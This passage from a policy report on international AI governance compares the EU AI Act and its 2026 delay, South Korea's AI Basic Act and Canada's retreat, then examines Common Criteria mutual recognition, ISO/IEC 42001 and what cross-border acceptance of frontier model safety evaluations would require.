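1. *Meet the requirements.* Pinsent Masons (2026) lists them as covering risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, as well as record-keeping, quality management and incident reporting. The company might check whether the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and make sure a recruiter can overrule it.
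2. *Use a standard, if there is one.* The legal requirements are broad. The Act asks for sufficiently representative data, for instance, without giving a number. A harmonised standard is a European technical document, written at the Commission's request, that turns such a phrase into something an engineer can check. Once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Regulators then start from the assumption that the company has met the requirement. Following the standard is optional, but a company that does something else has to justify it.
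3. *Assess conformity.* For recruitment software, the company does this itself. If it sold software that picks faces out of a crowd, it would need a notified body unless it had fully applied harmonised standards. A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has found competent, often with the help of accreditation.
4. *Declare and mark.* The company signs a declaration of conformity, appoints a representative in the EU, registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles.
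5. *Keep watching.* After the sale it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

The marking on this product is therefore the company's own claim, and no outsider has to examine the software before it goes on sale. The Hiroshima reporting form is similar, but the OECD can only remove a company from a list, whereas a Spanish authority can demand the company's documents, order the software off the market and impose a fine.

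Most of the standards for step 2 don't exist yet. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce them by April 2025. The first, EN 18286:2026, reached the Official Journal only this autumn, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to run its own work, and gives a presumption of conformity only with the Act's article on that subject. The Korean company could follow it fully and still have no agreed way to show that its data are good enough.

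### Assessors outside the EU

Article 39 lets a laboratory outside the EU do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with the laboratory's country. The laboratory must meet the Act's conditions, such as independence and competence, or equivalent ones. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Seoul could certify a face-recognition system for sale in Spain.

The Korean assessor would certify the system against EU rules, not Korean ones. Mutual recognition of this kind saves a company from hiring a European assessor, but the company must still meet every requirement. It also wouldn't help the recruitment company, which needs no outside assessor. Article 39 matters mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products that assessors already examine, such as medical devices.

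The EU has agreements on conformity assessment with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Each lists the kinds of product it covers, and none appears to include systems regulated under the AI Act. Extending an agreement to them would be partly a political decision. In May 2021, after Switzerland broke off talks on a wider treaty, the EU declined to update the medical device section of their agreement. Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market, although their devices were as safe as before.

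### The most capable models

The Act treats general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. Since August 2025 every provider of such a model has had to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

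A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to do this. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter is the closest thing to a frontier AI standard backed by law. A company that signs it agrees to look for four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that level and sends the Commission a report. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

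Signing the code is voluntary. By August 2025, 26 companies had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on that first list. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are also missing from the Hiroshima reports. But if they offer a model in the EU, the Act's legal duties apply even without signing the whole code, and they have to show some other way of meeting those duties.

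The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. It can also demand access to a model to test it, and Europalov describes the procedure the Commission adopted in July. The Commission can appoint independent experts and tell the company not to log the testers' activity, so the company can't learn which questions they ask. If the matter is urgent, it can stop a model from reaching the market before it formally opens a case. The testing network gives its members no such powers, though one member, the EU's AI Office, now has them through the Act.

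So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wanted to know how many there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter, The Future Society and other campaign groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, told EU leaders that the strictest duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results for itself. This seems right, since the reliability of a threshold measured in computing operations depends on how accurately the company counts them.

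This arrangement is unusual in that its frontier AI rules apply mostly to companies based outside the EU. Mistral is European, but the other large signatories are American, except Cohere, which is Canadian. In the earlier ten-state example, a club that excluded the reluctant state could do nothing about the frontier developer based there. A club with a big market can influence such a developer, as long as the developer wants to sell in that market. The Act has less reach over a model that never goes on sale. According to Europalov, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release.

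### The 2026 delay

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported. The change became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. The timetable is now:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
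| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Labels for deepfakes, disclosure by chatbots, fines for general-purpose model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by older generative systems; new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices |

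The recitals attribute the delay to late standards and slow national authorities. But lawmakers chose fixed dates regardless of progress on these standards, as The Legal 500 stresses, so companies may have to comply in December 2027 before the standards are ready. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, though the Commission can set AI requirements for it under machinery law, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ συμφώνησε σε απλούστερους κανόνες για το AI Act* (2026).

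High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt unless their maker significantly changes the design afterwards. The exemption applies to a type and model, so if the Korean company sold its recruitment software in Spain in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but it rewards companies that launch early and update little.

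Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU delayed the requirements instead of fixing them. Someone who thinks the requirements are about right could still agree that the EU delayed them without changing them much. Standards bodies have another 16 months for most uses, but they must turn almost the same list of requirements into standards.

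### Do companies apply EU rules everywhere?

The lawyer Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and expanded the idea in a 2020 book. She argues that the EU can regulate companies worldwide without a treaty if five conditions hold: a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, a willingness to set strict rules, customers who can't simply move elsewhere, and a product that is cheaper to make to a single standard than in several versions. Companies then follow the EU's rule everywhere, which she calls the de facto effect. The de jure effect occurs when other governments copy the rule into law, sometimes because exporters that already follow it want their domestic rivals to do the same.

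In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this to the Commission's draft. They expected parts of the draft to spread in both ways, and thought the company effect was particularly likely for some high-risk systems from large American technology companies. In their analysis, a lot depends on how early in development a company would have to split its product into an EU version and one for everyone else.

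The Act's rules differ quite sharply in whether they meet the condition about versions. A company can easily show users in Sweden a notice that they are talking to a chatbot and leave it out in Norway. But it only has to test once whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and the result holds everywhere. If the test leads the company to retrain the model, users in Nairobi get the safer version too. Protection against theft can't stop at the border either. The duties that matter most for frontier AI therefore seem more likely to take effect worldwide than the ones most people will notice.

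Companies can also keep a product out of the EU. In September 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier blamed such decisions on unpredictable European regulation, apparently meaning data protection law more than the AI Act. Withholding the models from European developers gave developers elsewhere no added protection.

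It is harder to show that the code of practice has changed what frontier developers do. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, more than a year before the code was ready. Much of the code's approach came from these documents, so in this respect the standard spread from companies to the regulator. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish such frameworks. A developer that has one today could attribute it to its own earlier choice, the EU code or the California law. Better evidence would come from duties that go beyond what the companies already did, such as reporting to a regulator. A clear case of the effect would be a developer delaying a release worldwide because of something the Commission asked.

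### South Korea's law, provision by provision

An introductory note to the Act, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, predicted that the Act would influence later rules as a trendsetter. South Korea is the best test of that prediction. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and Yoo (2026) describes the country as the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive AI law. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, writes that it follows the EU's law and Colorado's.

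| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Banned, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk | High-impact AI and generative AI |
| Bans | Yes | None |
| If it is unclear whether a system is covered | The provider decides and records why | The company can ask the science ministry |
| Check before sale | Self-assessment or a notified body, then CE marking | Companies should try to get certified |
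| Most capable models | Extra duties, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Safety duties from $10^{26}$ |
| Foreign companies | Every provider of a high-risk system needs a representative | Only companies above certain sizes do |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $20,400) |
| Start | In stages, 2025 to 2028 | 22 January 2026 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) calls the Korean classification simpler than the EU's. The two laws are most alike in outline. Both put most of their duties on systems that could seriously affect people, require labels on AI-made content, and have a separate layer for the most capable models. They differ most in enforcement. A company with a turnover of €1 billion that failed to label such content could in principle face a fine of €30 million in the EU. The Korean maximum for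 the same failure, which The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* gives as 30 million won, is less than a thousandth of that.

The Korean threshold for frontier models is also ten times higher than the EU's, so a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would have extra duties in the EU but not in Korea. However, Korea's science ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a practice, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

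South Korea's law is more than a copy of the EU AI Act. According to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, Korean legislators received their first AI bill in 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act the following year. The Korean law also has a large section on promoting industry, and the government wants Korea to be among the world's top three AI powers. Korea probably adopted the EU's categories because they were available and respectable, and set the penalties to suit its hopes of building its own frontier models. In the terms of Simmons and colleagues, this is partly learning or imitation, while competition pushes Korea away from the EU's approach.

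Like the EU, Korea has had trouble putting its law into practice. The ministry missed its own June 2025 deadline for draft rules and published them in September, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. In December, a few weeks before the law took effect, the Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI firms, and 98% said they were not ready to comply, DigiconAsia reported. Startups have an interest in saying so, but about half also didn't know what the law contained. Foreign companies now have to prepare too. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch in Korea, so the Korean market is beginning to have a small influence on companies abroad.

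### Canada changed course

Canada moved away from the EU's approach. In June 2022 its government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that, like the EU's draft, put the main duties on a class of riskier systems, and it later proposed amendments to bring the bill closer to the European text. The bill died in January 2025 for political reasons unrelated to AI, when parliament's session ended at the prime minister's request. The government then deliberately changed course. Evan Solomon, who became minister for AI that May, said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

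Canada sells far more to the United States than to Europe, and its AI companies compete with American ones for money and staff. When the US government turned against AI regulation in 2025, a European-style law became harder for Canada to adopt. The Brussels effect doesn't offset this pressure, because Canadian companies can follow EU rules for their EU customers whatever laws Canada passes. Canada remained interested in AI safety. It stayed in the testing network, has signed the Council of Europe's treaty and, according to Uuk, has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

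### What the delay did to imitators

If other governments were following the EU closely, its postponement should have slowed them down too. The clearest case is Norway, which is legally tied to EU rules. Its government opened a consultation on the EU's amendments on 30 October 2026, three months after they took effect, and the ministry's paper gives the same reasons as the EU (late standards, guidance and supervision), according to Teige. Norway was already behind schedule because of the EEA talks, so the amendments explain only part of its delay.

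Governments that had only borrowed from the Act were less affected by the postponement. Vietnam passed an AI law with its own risk tiers in December 2025, three weeks after the Commission proposed it. South Korea kept to its January date, and as Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) noted, its whole law was in effect before the EU's. The ministry did promise companies at least a year without fines or fact-finding investigations, but it had suggested a grace period before the Commission published its proposal. Colorado had postponed its law in August 2025, also before the Commission's proposal, and Canada's bill had already lapsed.

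The timing suggests that these governments had similar problems, mainly unfinished guidance and industry complaints, and did not copy the EU's delay. It also means that Korea could be the stricter enforcer for a while. If its grace period lasts only the minimum one year, companies with high-impact systems there could face fines from late January 2027, more than ten months before the EU's main high-risk rules apply.

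## Safety certificates accepted across borders: Common Criteria and ISO/IEC 42001

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's security certificates for IT products, which laboratories test against a shared rulebook called the Common Criteria. For example, a South Korean security certificate for a firewall or an office printer is accepted in 35 other countries, including Spain. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States set up the arrangement in 1998. It is probably the closest existing model for accepting AI safety certificates across borders. A laboratory in Seoul cannot yet certify an AI system for sale in Spain, because no agreement between the EU and South Korea covers such systems.

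AI already has its own international certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write many of the world's industrial standards. It covers how a company manages its AI work, whereas a Common Criteria certificate covers a product that a laboratory has tested by attacking it.

### Members that issue certificates and members that only accept them

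Some members of the Common Criteria arrangement run a national scheme that certifies products, and all the others accept the results. The arrangement calls the certifying members certificate authorizing participants, or issuers, and the rest certificate consuming participants. Common Criteria's *News and Events* put the total membership at 36 when Cyprus joined in August 2025. Eighteen members are issuers, if none has changed status since Qatar became the eighteenth in March 2023.

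The table sorts them by region. It draws on the lists in *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, from the users' forum CCUF, and *International Partners*, from Common Criteria India, and on later announcements.

| Region | Issue and accept | Only accept |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Türkiye and Cyprus | 9 | 11 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 6 | 4 |
| Middle East | 1 | 2 |
| North America | 2 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 1 |
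| Latin America | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement has grown only by adding accepting members, eight of which joined between mid-2018 and August 2025. The number of issuers was 18 in both January 2019 and March 2023, because Britain and New Zealand stopped issuing certificates while Poland and Qatar started. Poland took just over four years to go from accepting certificates to issuing them.

Britain's departure from the issuing members is more revealing because it was a founder. Its National Cyber Security Centre said in 2019 that testing individual products mattered less than it used to, few British buyers or developers wanted certificates, and running a scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. Britain still accepts other countries' certificates and helps write the requirements. An accepting member therefore gets most of the benefits without paying for a scheme, and a government has little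 reason to become an issuer unless its own companies want to certify their products nearby. This has helped spread certificates but has done much less to spread the ability to test. Ethiopia, the only African member, has accepted certificates since 2017 but does not issue them.

### From a laboratory in Japan to a ministry in Jordan

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell office printers to a ministry in Jordan, which joined as an accepting member in December 2024. The printers keep copies of scanned documents on an internal drive, so a thief who took the drive might be able to read them.

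The company starts by writing down what its printer protects and against whom. It can base this on a protection profile, a shared list of requirements for one kind of product. A group of companies, laboratories and government experts wrote the profile for printers and copiers and published its latest version in December 2025. Its requirements include encrypting stored documents and checking that software updates are genuine.

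A laboratory approved by the Japanese scheme then reads the design documents, tests the security functions and looks for ways around them. It sends its findings to the Japanese certification body, which checks the laboratory's work and can ask for more. If the certifiers are satisfied, they issue a certificate and a public report. The printer is then listed on the arrangement's website, where the ministry in Amman can look it up and skip the testing.

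The certificate covers one version of the printer, set up as the report describes. Certificates used to last indefinitely, so buyers couldn't tell whether an old one was still reliable. SOG-IS's *Certificate validity*, a paper from a smaller European group of issuers and accepting countries, points out that attackers keep learning, so an unchanged product can become unsafe. Since June 2019, Common Criteria certificates have moved to an archive list after five years unless the issuer extends them.

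Jordan's acceptance does not require the ministry to buy the printer. The arrangement is not legally binding, and an earlier text of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall". It also lets members reject a certificate for certain official uses, such as protecting classified information. The United States has gone further by generally requiring buyers for its national security systems to choose products certified against a profile that American officials have approved. A foreign certificate based on another profile is valid in the United States but doesn't help much with selling to the Pentagon.

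### How issuers check one another

A country that wants to issue certificates must first build a working scheme and then let existing issuers observe it in operation, a procedure called shadow certification. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Operating Procedures* (2004) requires each observer to have at least two years' experience as a certifier and to know how their own country accredits laboratories. The team reads the applicant's procedures and then spends two weeks with the scheme. Established issuers go through similar visits about every five years.

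The visitors have good reason to look closely, because their own governments will have to accept whatever the newcomer certifies. But they check whether the certifiers work properly, and a competent certifier can still miss a flaw in a product. Every country that relies on the certificate is then exposed to the same mistake. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia and their colleagues showed that widely used security chips from Infineon, a German company, had been generating weak encryption keys since at least 2012. Some of the affected products had high-level Common Criteria certificates. Estonia had to suspend the digital functions of roughly 750,000 identity cards until their holders updated them.

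### Why members now have to accept less

Common Criteria certificates carry a level from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At level 2, the laboratory mostly tests the product and reads an outline of its design. At level 4, it also reviews source code, and at level 7, the developer has to supply formal mathematical arguments about the design. A higher level doesn't mean that the product is more secure in every respect. For example, a company could claim only that its software keeps out casual intruders, and earn a level 4 certificate for that claim.

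Until 2014, members accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. The 2014 revision lowered the limit to level 2, except for products tested against a collaborative protection profile. An internationally endorsed technical community writes each of these profiles, which can include checks up to level 4.

The main reason was that evaluations at higher levels were hard to compare. They depend more on the laboratory's skill and judgement, so two laboratories could do very different amounts of work for the same nominal level. Deep evaluations were also slow and expensive, and a product could be out of date before it was certified. A collaborative profile sets out the checks every laboratory should make for one kind of product, so members can accept a deeper test because they know what it involved.

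The change hurt most for products that attackers can hold for as long as they like, such as bank cards. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), explains that results above the limit count only up to it. A German chip certified at level 5 would normally count as level 2 in Japan.

European countries already had their own solution in SOG-IS, the smaller group that produced the paper on expiry. Its members accepted certificates up to level 4 for ordinary products. For smart cards and some kinds of secure hardware, they accepted certificates up to level 7, but only from issuers that had qualified in that field. The 2010 agreement (SOG-IS (2010)) has separate annexes on how certification bodies qualify, what information participants give one another and what a certification report must contain.

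In February 2025, the EU replaced the national schemes behind that agreement with a single scheme in EU law, the EUCC. It uses the same Common Criteria but has only two levels, "substantial" and "high". All 27 EU countries must now recognise one another's certificates, which officials in the earlier group had chosen to do voluntarily. Public authorities are also more involved in issuing and supervising certificates at the high level. EU countries remain in the wider arrangement, where recognition still stops at a lower level of testing. The smaller group could agree to accept deeper tests than the wider one, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted.

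### The committee that writes AI standards

The members of the ISO/IEC committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, are national standards bodies, one for each country. Participating members have to vote on drafts and are expected to contribute to the work. Observing members receive the drafts and can comment, but they have no vote in the committee. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating and 26 observing members. In December 2020 the figures were 31 and 16, according to ISO.

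Each participating member has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote would count as much as China's. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and at least five countries must promise to send experts. A full international standard later goes to a wider ballot of national bodies. It again needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.

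But votes rarely settle what a standard contains, because experts in a working group have usually argued over the text for two or three years before it reaches a ballot. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions from one week in Versailles, and the default was unanimity. A country that only votes at the end can reject a text or ask for changes, but it has had little influence on the choices in it.

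The leading posts are therefore a better guide to influence than the vote count. The committee's business plan lists 19 of them, including those that partner committees fill in joint working groups:

| Country | Leading posts |
|---|---|
| United States | 4, including the chair and the committee manager |
| Ireland | 4 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each |

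The American standards body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, and the American chair's term lasts until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Among the countries with leadership posts, only China and South Africa are developing countries by the usual classifications, and the South African leads on behalf of a partner committee on language. Ireland's four posts suggest that size and wealth alone don't decide who leads, and that a small country can lead if it pays a few people to take part for years.

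China has done this on a much larger scale. According to China National Radio's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), Chinese officials say the country leads work on 29 basic international AI standards and has 155 expert registrations in the committee, with somebody in every working group. The committee had more than 800 experts in 2025, so Chinese experts would make up just under a fifth if each registration is a different person, which is not certain. China is also working with several other countries on a guide to the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and poisoned training data. China is outside the Common Criteria arrangement and the network of testing institutes, so this committee is one of the few places where Chinese and American experts write AI standards together.

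#### Poorer countries in the drafting

About a third of the committee's member countries are developing countries, a larger share than in most of the arrangements so far, but attendance is lower. More than 35 of the roughly 75 national bodies were due at the committee's April 2026 meeting, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The parent committee on information technology met in São Paulo two weeks later. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 26 national delegations, of which only India's and Nigeria's came from lower-middle-income countries and none came from a low-income country. Brazil hosted the meeting, and Peru attended as an observer.

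A standards body in Lusaka or Phnom Penh has to pay for its own experts, who must find time for frequent calls over several years. Singapore added two workshops to the April meeting, one with ANSI for Southeast Asian countries and one run by ISO for 15 countries. The ISO workshop covered how to apply existing standards, which does not necessarily help countries write them. A later draft with a Vietnamese or Laotian editor would be good evidence that the training had also helped with writing standards.

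#### How a text becomes a national standard

A national standards body can republish an ISO/IEC standard under its own name, translate it, change it or ignore it. Adoption is faster in Europe, where once the European standards organisations adopt a text, their national members must publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ISO/IEC 42001 became the European standard EN ISO/IEC 42001 in this way, and Estonia published it as EVS-EN ISO/IEC 42001, according to its standards body, EVS. The standard is a weak written rule, because Estonian companies are still free not to follow it.

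### ISO/IEC 42001 and the chain behind a certificate

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) classes it as a management-system standard, which requires an organisation to assign roles, set up risk processes and keep improving them. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave some out if it justifies the omission.

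Suppose a hospital in Kenya asks a Canadian supplier for the certificate. Four organisations or groups stand behind the piece of paper:

- The supplier sets up the management system and pays for the audit.
- A certifier, usually a private company, examines documents, interviews staff and issues the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a check every year.
- A national accreditation body confirms that the certifier is competent.
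- An international association of accreditation bodies has its members assess one another, so that they can rely on certifiers that other members have accredited. Its name is now Global Accreditation Cooperation.

The accreditation bodies vet certifiers roughly as Common Criteria issuers vet newcomers. The main difference is that the members are accreditation bodies instead of governments with secrets to protect. The hospital can also accept a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, and a careless buyer may not notice the lack of accreditation.

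For the first year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, accreditation bodies had no standard specifically for judging auditors of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 filled that gap in July 2025 by adding requirements to the general rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 explains that these auditors need specialised knowledge of areas such as data quality, ethics and transparency. An auditor who had only checked factories might accept a risk assessment that left out an obvious way for a chatbot to fail.

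Even an excellent auditor would not find out how dangerous a model is, because the audit doesn't set out to measure it. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The auditors looked at how the company makes and reviews decisions about AI. They did not test whether its models could help somebody build a weapon, and the certificate can stay valid while the company replaces those models several times. A firm that makes spam filters can earn exactly the same one. Good management should make it more likely that a company looks for dangers and acts on what it finds, so the certificate has some value for safety, but only indirectly. (It also gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.)

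Certifiers have begun to sell tests of products as well. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution, unrelated to the German BSI, launched three assessments alongside its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One prepares biometric systems for the EU's rules, while the institution waits to become a notified body under the AI Act. Another examines how a company controls the risks of a particular product. The third tests finished applications such as chatbots, and can measure whether answers are correct, relevant or toxic. This is much closer to Common Criteria, though it still tests whether a product does its job, not whether the underlying model could cause a disaster.

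#### How many companies have one

There are no good public figures on ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by region. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives worldwide totals for 16 management standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for general quality management and 96,709 for information security, but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

Even those figures should be read with care. The total for quality management was 837,978 a year earlier, and a rise of three-quarters in one year probably comes more from changes in who reported than from new certificates. ISO now takes its figures from a global database and counts a certificate only if an accredited certifier issued and uploaded it. This should give a more reliable count in time, but it will leave out companies that chose a cheap, unaccredited certifier, and such companies may be more common in some regions than in others.

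### A standard for testing generative AI

The most promising project for safety is ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to test systems that answer written prompts with text. According to ISO, it covers quality, including safety, and methods such as red teaming. It will also give guidance on interpreting and documenting results. In April 2026, when Singapore hosted the committee, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore described it as the first international standard of its kind. They hope it will make results easier to reproduce and compare.

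The project was already under way by then. Voting on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* from Serbia's standards body, ISS. Germany's standards body, DIN, dates the start of work to 12 September. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, which means the committee had registered it and experts were preparing a draft. It does not seem to have reached a later stage since. The draft still has to go through comments and a vote before publication.

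It will also be a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or members are not ready to agree on a full standard. This seems sensible because AI testing methods go out of date quickly. But the specification's title covers only text, so an agent that browses the web and spends money would need at least some further rules. MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, is helping to write the specification and says its purpose is to settle what makes a benchmark useful. A formal standard takes longer to produce than the institutes' shared guide did, but accreditation bodies can more easily use it to judge a laboratory, and countries outside the network can vote on it.

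### What accepting a frontier AI evaluation would take

No two governments appear to have agreed to accept each other's evaluations of frontier models. If Britain's institute tested an American company's new model and found that it could not carry out a serious cyberattack, there appears to be no agreement under which Kenya could rely on that result instead of repeating the test.

Kenya would first have to know that its citizens were using the model that Britain had tested. A Common Criteria certificate names a product version, but a developer can change a model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or tools without changing the name that customers see. Anybody can compute a digital fingerprint of an open model's file and compare it with the one in the certificate, but Kenya couldn't do this with a closed model. The developer would have to declare which version it runs in each country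 and tell the certificate's issuer about every change, and somebody would need the power to check what it reports.

#### Effort

Kenya would also need to know how hard the British testers had tried. The institutes once got scores nine points apart from one model, partly because one team had put more work into its instructions. For dangerous abilities this matters even more. If a model succeeds at an attack with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in $n$ attempts is

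$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts and about 98% in 200. A laboratory that stopped after ten would probably report that the model had failed, but an attacker who spent a weekend making more attempts could find that it sometimes succeeds.

Countries should therefore treat the two possible results differently. If Britain shows that the model *can* carry out the attack, Kenya needs little more than the evidence, however the testers got it. If Britain reports that it cannot, how far Kenya can rely on the result depends on how hard the testers tried. An agreement would have to set minimum testing requirements for negative results, including the number of attempts, the tools the model could use, the hours experts spent, and whether the testers could remove the model's safeguards or train it further.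 The 2014 revision of Common Criteria used profiles to solve a similar problem, and an AI agreement would need a profile for each kind of danger.

#### Secrecy

The best evidence would often be too risky to share. A transcript of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it, and test questions lose their value once they leak into a model's training data. Common Criteria members handle a milder form of this problem by publishing a short report and keeping the laboratory's detailed findings confidential. An AI agreement could do the same, but Kenya would then be accepting a conclusion without seeing how Britain reached it.

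One answer is for developers to submit their models for testing on data that stays in a closed environment. NIST opened a programme that works this way in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, and its first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. Kenyan experts could visit such a facility, as Common Criteria teams visit a new issuer, and see a few complete tests without taking anything away. Institutes that wanted to see everything would need much stricter security, so here too a small group might share full results while a larger one accepts the summaries.

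#### Expiry

Five years would be far too long for a frontier model's certificate to remain valid. A certificate should lapse when the developer retrains the model or gives it powerful new tools, and the agreement would have to say which smaller changes need only a partial retest. Common Criteria issuers already make a similar judgement when a company updates a certified product. The judgement is harder with AI because a little extra training can change a model's behaviour in unexpected areas.

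The certificate should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, even if the developer changes nothing. SOG-IS's argument about attackers applies even more strongly here, because outsiders keep finding better ways to get results from the same model. A finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability therefore becomes less reliable every month, though proof that it has one remains valid as long as the model stays the same.

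#### Competent testers

Someone would have to decide which laboratories were good enough. In October 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called for minimum testing standards like those in accounting and for certified independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

Singapore is setting up a scheme to accredit companies that test ordinary AI applications. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the scheme is free, is due to open by the third quarter of 2026, and will check the companies' skills, reputation and finances. Alex Leung, co-founder of Vulcan, one of the firms interested in joining, said that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or stock jailbreak prompts against a client's system. The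 scheme could weed out such firms in Singapore, and other countries could choose to accept its accreditations. But testing whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons requires different people, some with security clearances, and few private laboratories could employ them.

#### When repetition is worth the cost

Mutual recognition saves money by avoiding repeated tests, which matters when there are so few qualified testers. But repeated tests also catch errors. The institutes noticed the faults in their first joint test only because three of them had run it. If two had accepted the third's score, all three governments would have endorsed the mistake, much as many countries trusted certificates for the Infineon products that generated weak keys.

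This tradeoff is reasonable for ordinary products, and 36 countries seem content with it. Where a single mistake could harm people everywhere, I would want at least two issuers to test the model separately before anyone else relied on the result. Kenya could then accept a finding if Britain and, say, Japan agreed on it, and hold back if they disagreed.

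## The Financial Action Task Force: standards spread by peer review and public listing

Countries lose little by staying out of the Common Criteria, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is much harder to ignore. It writes rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, organises reviews of how well each country applies them, and publishes the names of countries that do badly. The G7 founded it in 1989 with a one-year mandate. According to FATF (2026), it now has about 40 members and a network of more than 200 jurisdictions, including nearly every country and many territories.

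No AI arrangement has spread a small group's rules that far, and people who design AI institutions have looked to the Task Force as an example. Microsoft included it among the models for AI governance in a 2024 volume on global governance. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) drew on it to propose certifying whole countries instead of companies or AI models.

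### Members, regional bodies and reviews

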